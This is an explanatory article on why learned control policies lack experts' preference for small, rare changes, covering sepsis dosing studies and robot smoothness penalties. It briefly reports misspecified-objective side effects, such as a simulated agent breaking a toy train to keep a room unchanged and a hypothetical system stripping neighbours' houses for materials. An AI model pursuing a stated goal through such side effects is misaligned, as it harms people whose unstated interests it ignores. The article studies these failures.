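# Behavioural inertia: the expert preference for small changes that learned policies lack

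## Kinds of inertia and why reward functions leave them out

Behavioural inertia is the tendency to continue what one is already doing, or to change it only slightly or rarely. Skilled people show it in many kinds of work. A nurse who has to raise a patient's blood pressure increases the drug dose a little, watches the monitor, and increases it again. A programmer fixing a bug usually changes a few lines and leaves the rest of the file alone. Machine-learning systems that do such jobs often lack this tendency. For example, one learned policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, changed doses abruptly where doctors tend to change them gradually. Whether that is a fault depends on why experts avoid large or frequent changes, and that question is unclear because "inertia" covers at least four different quantities.

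### Basic terms

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, a class of methods for making decisions in sequence. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the problem as an interaction between an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which responds to them. At each time step t, the agent receives a state s_t, which describes the situation (such as a patient's pulse and blood pressure), and picks an action a_t, such as a dose. The policy, π, maps states to actions. A reward function r(s_t, a_t), which someone has to write, gives each action in each state a numerical score.

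Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total score. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write that total as

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

where E is an average over everything chance might bring, and γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now. Nothing in this sum favours a gradual approach. If a dose of 8 is right and the reward function does not charge for the change, getting there over three steps only forgoes reward on the way.

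An agent can learn online, by trying actions and adjusting its policy to the rewards that follow. Researchers train agents offline, from a fixed set of records, when trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in much of healthcare. Levine and colleagues use the term behaviour policy, π_β, for whatever policy produced the records. In a hospital, the behaviour policy is the doctors' combined practice, and the learner cannot test actions the doctors did not take.

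### Four quantities under one name

The most literal kind of inertia is moving by small steps. Its measure is the size of the change from one action to the next:

|a_t − a_{t−1}|

Someone adjusting a shower tap turns it a little at a time. Engineers call this action smoothness, and many of them train robots for it. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), the robot earns a bonus that decays exponentially as the difference between successive joint commands grows. The stated reason is that oscillating joints could destabilise the robot or waste energy.

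Rare steps are another matter. Here the measure is a count:

N = the number of steps at which a_t ≠ a_{t−1}

Counting changes ignores their size, so a household that resets its thermostat twice a year has a low count even if it moves the dial five degrees each time. Counting makes sense when every change carries the same cost. *Near-Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Switching Costs* (2023) gives medicine as an example, since each change of treatment requires substantial human effort and time-consuming tests (though the cost it analyses is for replacing a whole policy, not for changing a single dose). *Let it Cook* (2026) uses a stricter notion, in which the agent learns when to take a special "wait" action. Waiting in this sense differs from repeating an action, since a patient on a constant drip is still receiving a drug.

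Closeness to past practice compares policies, not successive actions:

D(π, π_β)

where D is some measure of how differently the two policies choose in the same situations. A new cook who seasons the soup the way the kitchen always has keeps D small. Conservatism, in this literature, means holding a learned policy, or its estimates of value, close to what the data support.

Finally there is closeness to the world as it would have been:

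d(s_t, s′_t)

where s′_t is the state at the same moment under a baseline, often the course of events if the agent had done nothing. A plumber who mends a pipe and otherwise leaves the kitchen alone scores well. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe one way to compute such a distance: reduce the world to a few key features, predict them once under the agent's policy and once under a "null policy", and measure how far apart the two predictions lie. A penalty on that distance is an impact regulariser.

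A controller can score low on one of these quantities and high on another. If it turns a valve by a hundredth of a turn a thousand times an hour, each change is tiny but the number of changes is very large. The formula chosen for "smoothness" can also determine whether a reward function favours few changes or small ones. Suppose an action has to move from 0 to 8. If the penalty is the square of each change, one jump incurs a penalty of 64 and eight unit steps incur a total of 8, which favours the gradual route. The exponential bonus for the lunar robot can favour the jump instead. For one joint, with both the weight and the sensitivity constant set to 1, a jump of 8 loses about 1 unit of bonus, whereas eight unit steps lose about 5 in total. A term that an engineer adds to encourage smooth motion may therefore penalise a sudden jump less than a gradual change.

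The size of an action is also a poor guide to the size of its effect. Confirming a deletion takes one keystroke but can destroy a lot of data, while keeping a patient's blood pressure constant may require changing the dose all day. Abrupt actions can also be standard practice, such as a shock from a defibrillator. The choice of baseline matters too. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated agent that was penalised for any departure from the starting state of a room. The agent broke a toy train that was running round a track, because the broken train would stay in place.

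### Why a stated reward omits them

Reward functions leave out inertia partly for a technical reason. An ordinary reward function takes only the current state and action as inputs, and these are not enough to compute any of the four quantities. Step sizes and counts also require the previous action, distance from past practice requires the behaviour policy, and distance from a baseline requires a state that never occurred. Some of these gaps are easy to fix if the designer thinks to do it. The method in *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the last three actions to the state, so that a penalty on change becomes an ordinary reward term. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that, without careful feature engineering, rewards that add up step by step cannot easily express preferences that extend over time, such as the desire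 to keep a promise.

People who write reward functions also tend to think in terms of outcomes, such as whether the patient survives or the robot reaches the door. If a sudden change in dosage kills patients, a reward for survival already counts against it, so no separate term for sudden changes is needed. This fails when the harm is never recorded, or is so rare that the data contain too few cases to learn from.

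Learned policies can also lack inertia where the reward is nearly neutral between actions. Suppose a policy takes whichever action has the higher estimated value, and the estimates for two actions are 5.00 and 5.01. A trivial change in the state can reverse their order, and the policy then switches actions with almost no effect on its score. *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia* (2021) describes agents that choose different actions at consecutive steps though the states differ only slightly, and notes that researchers often neglect this oscillation because they judge policies by cumulative reward alone. The paper's remedy substantially reduced oscillation on driving tasks and several Atari games with almost no loss of performance, so the extra switching was adding little reward in those tasks.

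A designer who adds a penalty for change must also choose its weight, and there is seldom a market price to guide the choice. In a hospital, for example, the designer would have to decide how many points of blood pressure are worth fifteen minutes of a nurse's time. In practice, engineers try several weights and keep one that works. The experiments on a flying robot in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0 on the change between consecutive actions. With a plain penalty, the robot learned its task only at 0.02, and even then training became unstable towards the end. At the larger weights, the penalty overwhelmed the reward for the task. A version in which the penalty took effect only past a threshold worked at all three weights. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement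 Learning* (2026) reports a similar difficulty, that a penalty strong enough to smooth the policy can keep it from choosing rewarding actions if it applies from the start of training. Its solution is to raise the weight gradually. These fixes make training succeed but provide little information about how much a change burdens anyone, so a weight chosen because a robot learned to fly is weak evidence about the right weight in a hospital.

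Reward functions also omit preferences that experts leave unsaid. Shah and colleagues observe that a reinforcement learner optimises only the features in its reward function, so the designer must specify what to do and also the much larger set of things not to do. People forget the second set because the world around them already satisfies it. Nobody thinks to tell a household robot to spare the vases, for example, because the vases are intact and everyone already walks around them. Taylor and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that an optimiser will often push the variables missing from its objective to extreme values. The size of a change in dose can be such a variable, as can the comfort of the passengers in *goal completion algorithm ideas*, a forum post about a rocket whose stated goal penalises only time. Taylor and colleagues also give the example of a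 system that builds a house for a homeless family with materials stripped from the neighbours' houses. A designer could add a penalty for that after discovering it, but could not add one for every such side effect in advance.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compared what three experts said while teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening of the airway through the front of the neck, with a full list of steps. On average the experts omitted 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. In interviews about the same procedure, structured prompting raised the share of steps they described from 44 to 66 per cent, which still left out about a third. A restraint that experts never break is probably even harder to put into words than the things they do, though the study did not test that.

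The evidence on written criteria is much larger but less direct. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, including software maintainers' decisions to accept or refuse a proposed change. They predicted the judgments once from criteria that a program or a written rubric could express, and once with a model that also learned from the texts themselves. The second method did better, with a gap in software engineering of 8 to 28 per cent depending on the task. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the whole gap is tacit knowledge, and judging a finished patch differs from habitually making small ones. Still, the result counts against the idea that a long enough rubric would capture everything.

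Ordinary users also leave things out of their requests. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 AI models on 205 simulated requests with unstated conditions. For instance, a user who asks a model to "delete old documents to free up space" doesn't want it to delete active projects or files without a backup. The best model met every condition in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. This result overstates how often models fail in everyday use, since they kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, and the models date from the beginning of 2026.

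### A worked cost of change

A small calculation shows what happens when the reward does include a price for change. Let a* be the dose that would be right if changing were free, and let a_{t−1} be the last dose. Charge for missing the target and for moving, in each case by the square of the distance:

(a_t − a*)² + λ(a_t − a_{t−1})²

The number λ is the price of moving relative to the price of being wrong. To find the cheapest dose, set the derivative with respect to a_t to zero, which gives 2(a_t − a*) + 2λ(a_t − a_{t−1}) = 0, and solve:

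a_t = (a* + λa_{t−1}) / (1 + λ)

The new dose is a weighted average of the target and the old dose. Suppose the target is 8 and the starting dose is 0. With λ = 0, the dose jumps straight to 8. With λ = 1, it goes to 4, 6 and then 7, halving the remaining distance each time. With λ = 3, it goes to 2, 3.5 and then about 4.6. This rule minimises the penalties for the current step only. Minimising their undiscounted sum over all future steps, again with λ = 1, gives roughly 4.9, 6.8 and 7.6. The curve has the same shape but rises somewhat faster, because getting close to the target early also reduces later penalties for missing it.

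The same rule slows an urgent change. If the patient's blood pressure is collapsing and the dose ought to be 8 now, λ = 1 still gives a dose of 4. Multiplying the penalty for missing the target by 9 raises the first dose to 7.2, but then someone has to choose a weight for urgency as well. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) reports a version of this problem in simulated characters learning to imitate human movement. A large penalty on changes of action improved imitation of the other motions, but learning failed on the backflip.

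A chart that reads 4, 6, 7 does not show that change itself had any drawback. The calculation assumes the target is known from the start, but a nurse who is titrating (adjusting a dose in steps while watching the response) may go slowly because she does not yet know that 8 is right. There are four main explanations for such a record. The first is that change itself takes effort, causes wear or shocks the patient, and the reward function should penalise it. The second is that experts keep to familiar actions because nobody knows what unfamiliar ones would do, so a learned policy should stay close to recorded practice. The third is that experts are protecting things nobody thought to list, which is a reason to limit how far an agent moves the world from its baseline. The fourth is that the slowness is mere habit, which doctors call therapeutic inertia when they fail to start or step up a treatment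 though its goal is unmet. In that case, the policy that jumps could be better.

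## A sepsis treatment policy that changed doses abruptly

The clearest documented case of a learned policy without inertia comes from intensive care. Severe sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that organs begin to fail. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Nobody has established the best doses, but hospitals have records of many thousands of patients who received different doses. Several research groups have trained policies on those records.

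### The AI Clinician

In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the best-known of these systems in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They argued that doctors were using fluids and vasopressors suboptimally and were probably harming some patients. Imperial College London's news article *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* gives the number of patient records as 96,000. The system divides a stay in intensive care into steps. At each step it picks one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 possible actions. Komorowski and colleagues scored treatments from −100 to +100 and had the algorithm find those that maximised expected survival at 90 days.

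*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) describes a related system that used the same 25 actions but estimated their value with a neural network. It also gave rewards during treatment, with the policy losing points when a patient's organ-failure score or blood lactate rose. At the end, the policy gained 15 points if the patient survived the hospital stay and lost 15 if the patient died. Neither system's reward function includes the previous dose.

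### The jump count

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, adapted the neural-network method and measured how abruptly the resulting policy changed the vasopressor dose. Abrupt changes concerned them because norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change of dose affects patients almost at once. A rapid increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm, and a rapid decrease can make blood pressure collapse. Fluids act over hours, so the study left them out.

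The policy learned from the records of 20,938 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database from US hospitals, and Jia and colleagues tested it on 2,160 others. They represented each of the five vasopressor levels by its median dose, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute: 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. The largest possible change in one step is therefore 0.786, from no drug to the top level or back. Doctors usually call a dose above 0.5 high and rarely give more than 1.0.

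For each test patient, Jia and colleagues found the largest change in dose from one time step to the next, both in what the doctors had given and in what the policy recommended. They then modified the policy to discourage abrupt changes and repeated the analysis.

| | Doctors | First learned policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one jump of 0.786 | 57 (2.6%) | 756 (35%) | 170 (7.87%) |
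| Share of time on a vasopressor | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The first policy made the largest possible jump in about 13 times as many patients as the doctors did. Because a single jump is enough for a patient to be counted, the policy may still have been steady most of the time. If each patient had 15 steps and jumps fell at random, a 2.8 per cent chance of a jump at each step would be enough to affect 35 per cent of patients.

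### How the fix worked

Jia and colleagues made two alterations. They added a feature to the state that records how far the vasopressor dose has moved from the previous one, so that the network can take recent changes into account. They also added a term to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

λ · max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

Here V_change is the recommended dose minus the previous dose, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75. With these five dose levels, only a move between zero and the top level exceeds that limit. A move from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it incurs no penalty.

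This penalty discourages one specific move, unlike a penalty on all change, such as the squared penalty that turns one jump into a series of steps. A policy could avoid the narrower penalty by stopping for a single step at the lowest dose, and the jump count would not include that detour. The actual improvement was probably broader, since Jia and colleagues also plotted every patient's largest change and found the new recommendations much smoother overall.

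The penalty as written would also give standard training almost nothing to learn from. Standard training relies on how tiny adjustments to the network change the penalty. But the penalty depends on the recommended dose, which belongs to whichever action the network values most, and a tiny adjustment usually leaves that choice unchanged. The published code may handle this in some other way. But Jia and colleagues report the two alterations only in combination, so the extra state feature may account for most of the effect.

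### Fewer jumps or less drug?

The modified policy also used vasopressors less often, 24 per cent of the time instead of 38, and many of the doctors' patients never received one. Giving a drug less often leaves fewer chances to change its dose abruptly, so some of the difference in jumps must come from how often vasopressors were given.

One correction is to divide the share of patients with a jump by the share of time on the drug. This gives 0.17 for the doctors, 0.92 for the first policy and 0.33 for the modified one. The first policy's figure is about five times the doctors', compared with 13 times in the raw count, and the fix reduced it by about 64 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent in the raw count. The correction is crude because a jump requires the top dose, not just any dose. But it suggests that differences in drug use explain a good part of the gap between the first policy and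 the doctors, and a smaller part of the fix's effect.

### What a four-hour step hides

The length of a time step matters more. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), an earlier paper in the same line of work, averaged patients' measurements over four-hour blocks. According to *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025), the AI Clinician made four hours the convention, and nearly all later studies of sepsis kept it. The vasopressor action for a block is the highest dose the patient received during it.

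Suppose a nurse starts norepinephrine at 0.1 and adds 0.1 every half hour, reaching 0.8 after three and a half hours. The nurse raised the dose in small steps, but the four-hour data show a single jump from zero to the top level. Some of the doctors' 57 jumps may be like this. The four-hour blocks can also hide abrupt changes, because if a dose rises sharply and falls again within a block, only its peak appears in the data.

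The comparison between the policy and the doctors is still fair in one respect, because Jia and colleagues measured both on the same coarse scale, and the policy's successive targets were further apart. But the harms that worried them happen within minutes, and a target for the next four hours doesn't specify how the nurse should reach it. Setting the pump straight to the policy's top dose of 0.786 would be dangerous, but if she approached that dose in steps of 0.1, the patient might never experience a sudden change.

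No one carried out the recommendations either, so at each step the policy was responding to a patient whom doctors had treated in their own way. For example, the policy might recommend the top dose for a patient with very low blood pressure. If the doctor gives fluids instead and the pressure recovers, the policy might recommend no vasopressor four hours later. That counts as a jump of 0.786, although the patient never experienced it. If the doctor had followed the first recommendation, the patient would have been in a different state four hours later, and the policy might have reduced the dose gradually or jumped again. The 35 per cent therefore describes the policy's recommendations for patients under the doctors' treatment, and doses could have changed more or less abruptly if the doctors had followed the policy.

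### The price of smoothness

Jia and colleagues fitted a model of how patients' conditions change under treatment and used it to calculate each policy's expected reward without trying it on patients. The first policy's estimated reward was 3.74 points higher than the doctors'. The modified, smoother policy's was 0.91 points higher, about a quarter of the first policy's gain.

The three quarters of the apparent benefit lost by smoothing the doses may never have existed. Harm from a jump could lower the score only through organ failure, lactate or death. Doctors seldom made such jumps, and when they did, the patient was presumably already in a crisis. The records can therefore hardly show what would happen if a doctor abruptly gave the top dose to a patient in a steadier condition. This makes the estimate for the first policy weakest for the abrupt dose changes that set it apart from the doctors.

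Jia and colleagues also compared the recommended doses with the doses patients actually received, and found that mortality was lowest where the two matched. This held for both the first policy and the modified one, so it doesn't show which is better. The pattern probably also reflects how ill the patients were. Doctors gave no vasopressor 85 per cent of the time, and a policy can most easily match their doses for patients who plainly don't need one.

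The claim that the modified policy is safer thus rests on what clinicians already believed about sudden dose changes. The drug's short half-life makes that belief plausible, but the experiment did not test it, which would require a trial comparing gradual with rapid dosing. The study shows only that a policy can score well on a reasonable-looking reward while its dose targets fluctuate much more than doctors' do.

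### When doctors do too little

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that doctors' restraint is always wise, and so that the policy should simply be made to behave more like them. The team, which included Komorowski, examined the AI Clinician itself. They worked with clinical experts to define four hazardous choices, two of too little treatment and two of too much.

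The records contained 29,089 moments when a patient's mean arterial pressure was below 55 mm Hg, which is low enough to threaten the organs. In 53.7 per cent of them, doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid. When pressure was above 95, doctors gave the maximum vasopressor dose only 2.5 per cent of the time. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous choices than the doctors in three of the four categories. There was no significant difference in the fourth, which was withholding fluids from patients who had low blood pressure and probably too little fluid in the circulation.

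Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, which they set by trial and error. Across all four categories, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous choices in 984,269 recorded decisions. The original AI Clinician recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, about 12 per cent fewer than the doctors. The retrained policy also recommended low doses of vasopressor more often.

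The 53.7 per cent is not necessarily a failure rate. The untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so doctors may have decided that these patients could tolerate low blood pressure. Some were probably dying patients whom the researchers had tried to exclude. There is also no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, and Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after the flagged decisions. The researchers suggest that staff sometimes left very sick patients on a high dose by mistake after the need had passed, so some of the overtreatment may also have been due to inertia.

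The value estimates in this study should also be treated with caution. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. Some of the drop from 99.5 to 90 is automatic, because the new reward subtracts points for hazards. But if the scale is still the AI Clinician's, with a maximum of 100, then 99.5 means that almost every patient would survive, which is very hard to believe of sepsis in intensive care.

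None of the four hazards concerns how abruptly the dose changes. Under Festor and colleagues' reward, jumping from no dose to the top dose would be an acceptable way to stop neglecting a patient with very low blood pressure. So would a small first dose, which also satisfies Jia and colleagues' rule. The two repairs are therefore compatible, and together they distinguish how soon a doctor acts from how much she changes the dose at once. The word "caution" tends to blur the two, but the case for small dose changes does not support waiting.

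### Building small steps into the actions

A designer can also make large jumps impossible instead of penalising them. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried this for norepinephrine in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control*. In their "stepwise" design, the policy chooses a change from the current dose, for example −0.1, −0.05, 0, +0.05 or +0.1, and the state includes the current dose so the choice can depend on that dose. With a limit of 0.1 per step, going from 0.05 to 0.5 takes at least five steps.

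In a first evaluation, a stepwise policy with a limit of 0.2 did best. Its recommended actions had a 75.1 per cent chance of beating the doctors' average estimated value, against 56.3 per cent for a policy that could choose any dose in the range. This suggests that restricting a policy to small steps may not make it perform much worse. But the result comes from a value model fitted to old records, and Zou and colleagues did not include the stepwise design in their later evaluation with a fuller reward function. The threefold improvement they emphasise came from policies that choose among fixed blocks of dose, which can still jump from the lowest block to the highest.

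Limiting the size of each change does not make changes rare either, because a policy could still adjust the dose slightly at every step. The best stepwise policy agreed with doctors' norepinephrine dosing only 11.7 per cent of the time. The limit did not extend to the second vasopressor, vasopressin, which the same policy recommended 97.3 per cent of the time and doctors used 38.8 per cent of the time. With the smaller limit of 0.1, recommended vasopressin use ranged from 12.4 to 82.9 per cent, depending on how strongly training penalised unfamiliar actions. All the patients were already receiving norepinephrine, so the design leaves out the decision to start it, when the dose jumps from zero.

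A different approach is to improve the reward. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, kept the four-hour blocks and the 25 actions but learned a reward from discharge summaries, the accounts that doctors write when a patient leaves. A language model graded each patient's course from 1 to 5, taking into account complications and recovery as well as survival. The resulting policy did about as well as survival-based ones on mortality. Closer agreement with it was associated with lighter treatment, whereas the survival-based policies tended to be more aggressive. This supports the idea that doctors care about burdens that a survival score doesn't measure. However, Tan and colleagues measured burden by the average amount of treatment, so a steady high dose counts as a heavier burden than a dose that swings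 between low levels. Their result is relevant to how much drug to give, but it doesn't show how much burden a change of dose adds.

### Changing the time step

The other response is to use time steps shorter than four hours. Sun and Tang note that *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) found a significantly different policy with one-hour steps. They then compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive care stays. Under the more stable of their two training methods, policies learned with one- and two-hour steps did best overall, but the differences were small. When they scored the policies on four-hour data, those trained with one-, two- and four-hour steps had almost identical values of 94.87, 94.87 and 94.92 out of 100, compared with 94.09 for the doctors.

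Shorter time steps show more of the titration but make a policy harder to evaluate. The usual method gives more weight to the records of patients whom doctors happened to treat as the policy would have. Fewer patients match at every step as the number of decisions grows. On one-hour data, the evaluation of the one-hour policy effectively used about 48 patients' records, out of a test set of roughly 2,750. Sun and Tang did not count dose jumps, so their results do not establish whether the abrupt changes that Jia and colleagues found would persist with a shorter step.

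Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, show that long blocks can reverse cause and effect as well as hide detail. They studied insulin, which intensive-care staff also titrate. In the records of 12,238 patients, staff typically raised the insulin rate 14 minutes after a high glucose reading and lowered it 8 minutes after a low one. Researchers commonly pair the treatment in one block with the measurements from the block before, so that the policy does not use measurements taken after the treatment. Suppose a nurse sees a high reading at 10:10 and raises the insulin at 10:24, both in the block from 8:00 to 12:00. In the processed data, the increase appears as a response to the average reading between 4:00 and 8:00, and the high reading that prompted it appears afterwards, as if the extra insulin had caused it.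 Blocks reversed more than 70 per cent of the reading-and-response pairs that the study examined.

To test how this affects a policy, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of diabetic patients that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies. Because the patients were virtual, the researchers could run each learned policy and compare its performance in the simulator with the standard estimate from past records. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had generated the data, including those trained to imitate it. Yet the estimate predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than those policies achieved.

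These numbers do not transfer directly to sepsis. The simulation involved a different drug, its decisions came at random intervals unrelated to the patient's condition, and it used a different estimation method from Jia and colleagues. But the finding makes it harder to trust a gain of 3.74 points over doctors on four-hour data, and so harder to conclude that making the policy smoother sacrifices most of a real gain. The finding also applies to much of the field, since 43 of the 50 medical studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had resampled their data in time. Only three of the 50 had tested a policy in a trial on people.

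Shorter time steps don't fully solve the problem either. When Frost and colleagues recorded a decision every ten minutes, a dose that the simulated clinician had set once and left for two hours became twelve decisions. Policies trained on this version did better than those trained on blocks, but worse than those trained on the original timings. Frost and colleagues suspect that each extra decision gave the policy another chance to make a mistake. Their preferred method keeps the real interval between decisions and discounts future reward by the time elapsed, so leaving a dose unchanged for two hours still counts as one decision. Vasopressor records in that form would show whether doctors reach a high dose in one change or eight, and a jump count could then measure the changes patients actually receive.

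## The view that change has a cost: penalties on action changes

Robot engineers have a clear reason to penalise a policy for changing its actions, because they can measure the effects. A motor that keeps reversing draws current, heats up and wears out, even if the machine around it barely moves. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on a small drone whose learned controller had to follow a pilot's commands for how fast to turn. The best controller from an earlier project, Neuroflight, drew 22.87 amps on average, and its oscillating commands could overheat the motors. Controllers the team trained to avoid such oscillation drew 4.86 amps.

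The smoother controllers also followed the pilot less closely. Their average error was 9.28 degrees per second, against 5.19 for Neuroflight, but Mysore and colleagues judged this acceptable for real flight. If changing an action is undesirable in itself, as using fuel is, a good policy should accept some loss of accuracy to avoid it. Safety is another reason to penalise change, since people near a jerking robot arm or car cannot predict what it will do next. Industrial controllers have long used a similar penalty, known as move suppression.

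### Charging for the change

The simplest method subtracts the charge from the reward:

r′_t = r(s_t, a_t) − λ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖

The double bars give the length of the difference when an action has several parts, such as four motor speeds. The penalty affects the policy indirectly. Most of the methods below train two networks together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The actor can respond to the penalty only after it appears in the critic's estimates, which are noisy.

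Mysore and colleagues therefore put the charge into the actor's own training objective, where the algorithm can compute exactly how each adjustment to the network affects it. Their method, CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), maximises

J − λ_T‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

where J is the usual objective. The temporal term, with weight λ_T, compares the actions in two successive states. The spatial term, with weight λ_S, compares the action in the real state with the action in an imagined one, s̄_t, which the algorithm makes by adding a little random noise to s_t.

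Smoothing a trained policy's output with a filter, instead of changing the policy itself, can make control worse. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a trained controller in a simple tracking task. Some caused overshoot and oscillation, and one caused a complete loss of control. A network learns how the machine responds to its commands, and a filter changes that response. The same could happen to a dosing policy if a hospital trained it to make large dose changes and then capped their size.

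A charge on every change can also make a policy sluggish. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, responded with Grad-CAPS, which charges for changes in the change:

‖(a_{t+1} − a_t) − (a_t − a_{t−1})‖

Grad-CAPS does not penalise a driver for turning the wheel steadily further into a bend, but it penalises every reversal by one who twitches left and right. Its final version also scales the penalty by the net movement over the two steps, so that it works for large and small actions alike. In a test of following a cosine wave, where rewards closer to zero are better, the ordinary policy scored −16.6, CAPS −20.7 and Grad-CAPS −14.2. CAPS had the smallest average change between actions (0.09, against 0.17 for Grad-CAPS and 0.29 for the ordinary policy), but it flattened the wave it was supposed to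 follow.

These formulas favour quite different behaviour. Suppose a dose stays at 0 for a while, changes, and then stays at its final level. The table gives the total penalty for going to 8 in one jump, for going there in eight steps of 1, and for making eight changes back and forth between 0 and 1.

| What each step is charged for | One jump to 8 | Eight steps of 1 | Eight changes between 0 and 1 |
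|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Square of the change | 64 | 8 | 8 |
| Change in the change | 16 | 2 | 16 |
| The same, scaled by net movement | 2.0 | 1.5 | 15.5 |
| Any change at all, at 1 each | 1 | 8 | 8 |

A penalty on the plain size of changes, as in CAPS, is the same for a single jump as for a gradual climb to the same dose. It discourages needless movement, such as going up and coming back down. Scaling the Grad-CAPS penalty also makes it favour the climb much less. Only the squared penalty and the unscaled Grad-CAPS penalty give a strong reason to titrate. A method can therefore be very good at removing tremor and still leave a policy free to jump, the fault that Jia and colleagues found in the sepsis policy.

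### Limiting how strongly a policy reacts

Another family of methods limits the policy's sensitivity to its inputs. A policy is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if, for every pair of states,

‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ ≤ K‖s − s′‖

With K = 2, a sensor reading that shifts by 0.1 can move the action by at most 0.2. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute the exact K of a large neural network, so engineers push down something related to it. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, offered their method, LCP, as a replacement for smoothing rewards and filters in walking robots. It penalises

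E[ ‖∇_s log π(a|s)‖² ]

The penalty is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of an action changes as the state changes. For a policy that picks a single number from a bell curve with mean m(s) and fixed spread σ, it equals (dm/ds)²/σ², so it grows as the policy's response to the state gets steeper. Engineers still use it, and *DAMP* (2026) adds it to the training of a humanoid.

*LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes jittery actions to noisy observations and an oversensitive policy, and addresses each with a network layer. One layer learns to filter noise frequencies out of the observations. The other limits the policy's sensitivity by penalising the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input.

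A single limit for all situations is too crude, because a driver should react strongly to a child at the kerb and hardly at all to a passing cloud. Some methods therefore encourage similar actions only in states that the system's own movement connects. L2C2 (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint) compares the current state with imagined ones no further away than the next state. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, found three reasons why the original version smoothed too little. One arises in high dimensions. L2C2 gave nearby states more weight, but it measured distance by the largest of many random offsets. With 30 state variables, the largest offset averages 97 per cent of the maximum, so nearly every state counted as far away and received almost the minimum weight. Another reason is that the original averaged over all the data,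 including states where the policy was already smooth. The new version concentrates on the worst cases.

*Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026) presents ASAP, a method that treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state, and uses no imagined states. A second output of the network predicts the coming action from that previous state, and ASAP penalises the policy for departing from the prediction. It also applies the Grad-CAPS penalty.

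All of these methods penalise rough motion, but a policy can still move roughly and accept the penalty. Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, object that on harder terrain the task rewards outgrow a fixed penalty and the motion stops being smooth. They set limits on roughness instead. As a joint nears its limit, training becomes increasingly likely to end the run early, so the policy loses all the reward it would have earned later. In simulation, this reduced the rate of change of the upper-body commands to 0.65, compared with 1.72 under a set of smoothness rewards and 1.76 under LCP.

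The arms may accelerate at up to 20 radians per second squared and the legs at up to 600, because legs have to absorb shocks from uneven ground. The penalty for a change thus depends on which limb is moving. But Panchal and colleagues chose these limits by measuring how an ordinary policy moved and tightening the range for the arms, not by finding the point at which a motor wears out or a bystander gets hurt.

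### Repeating the last action

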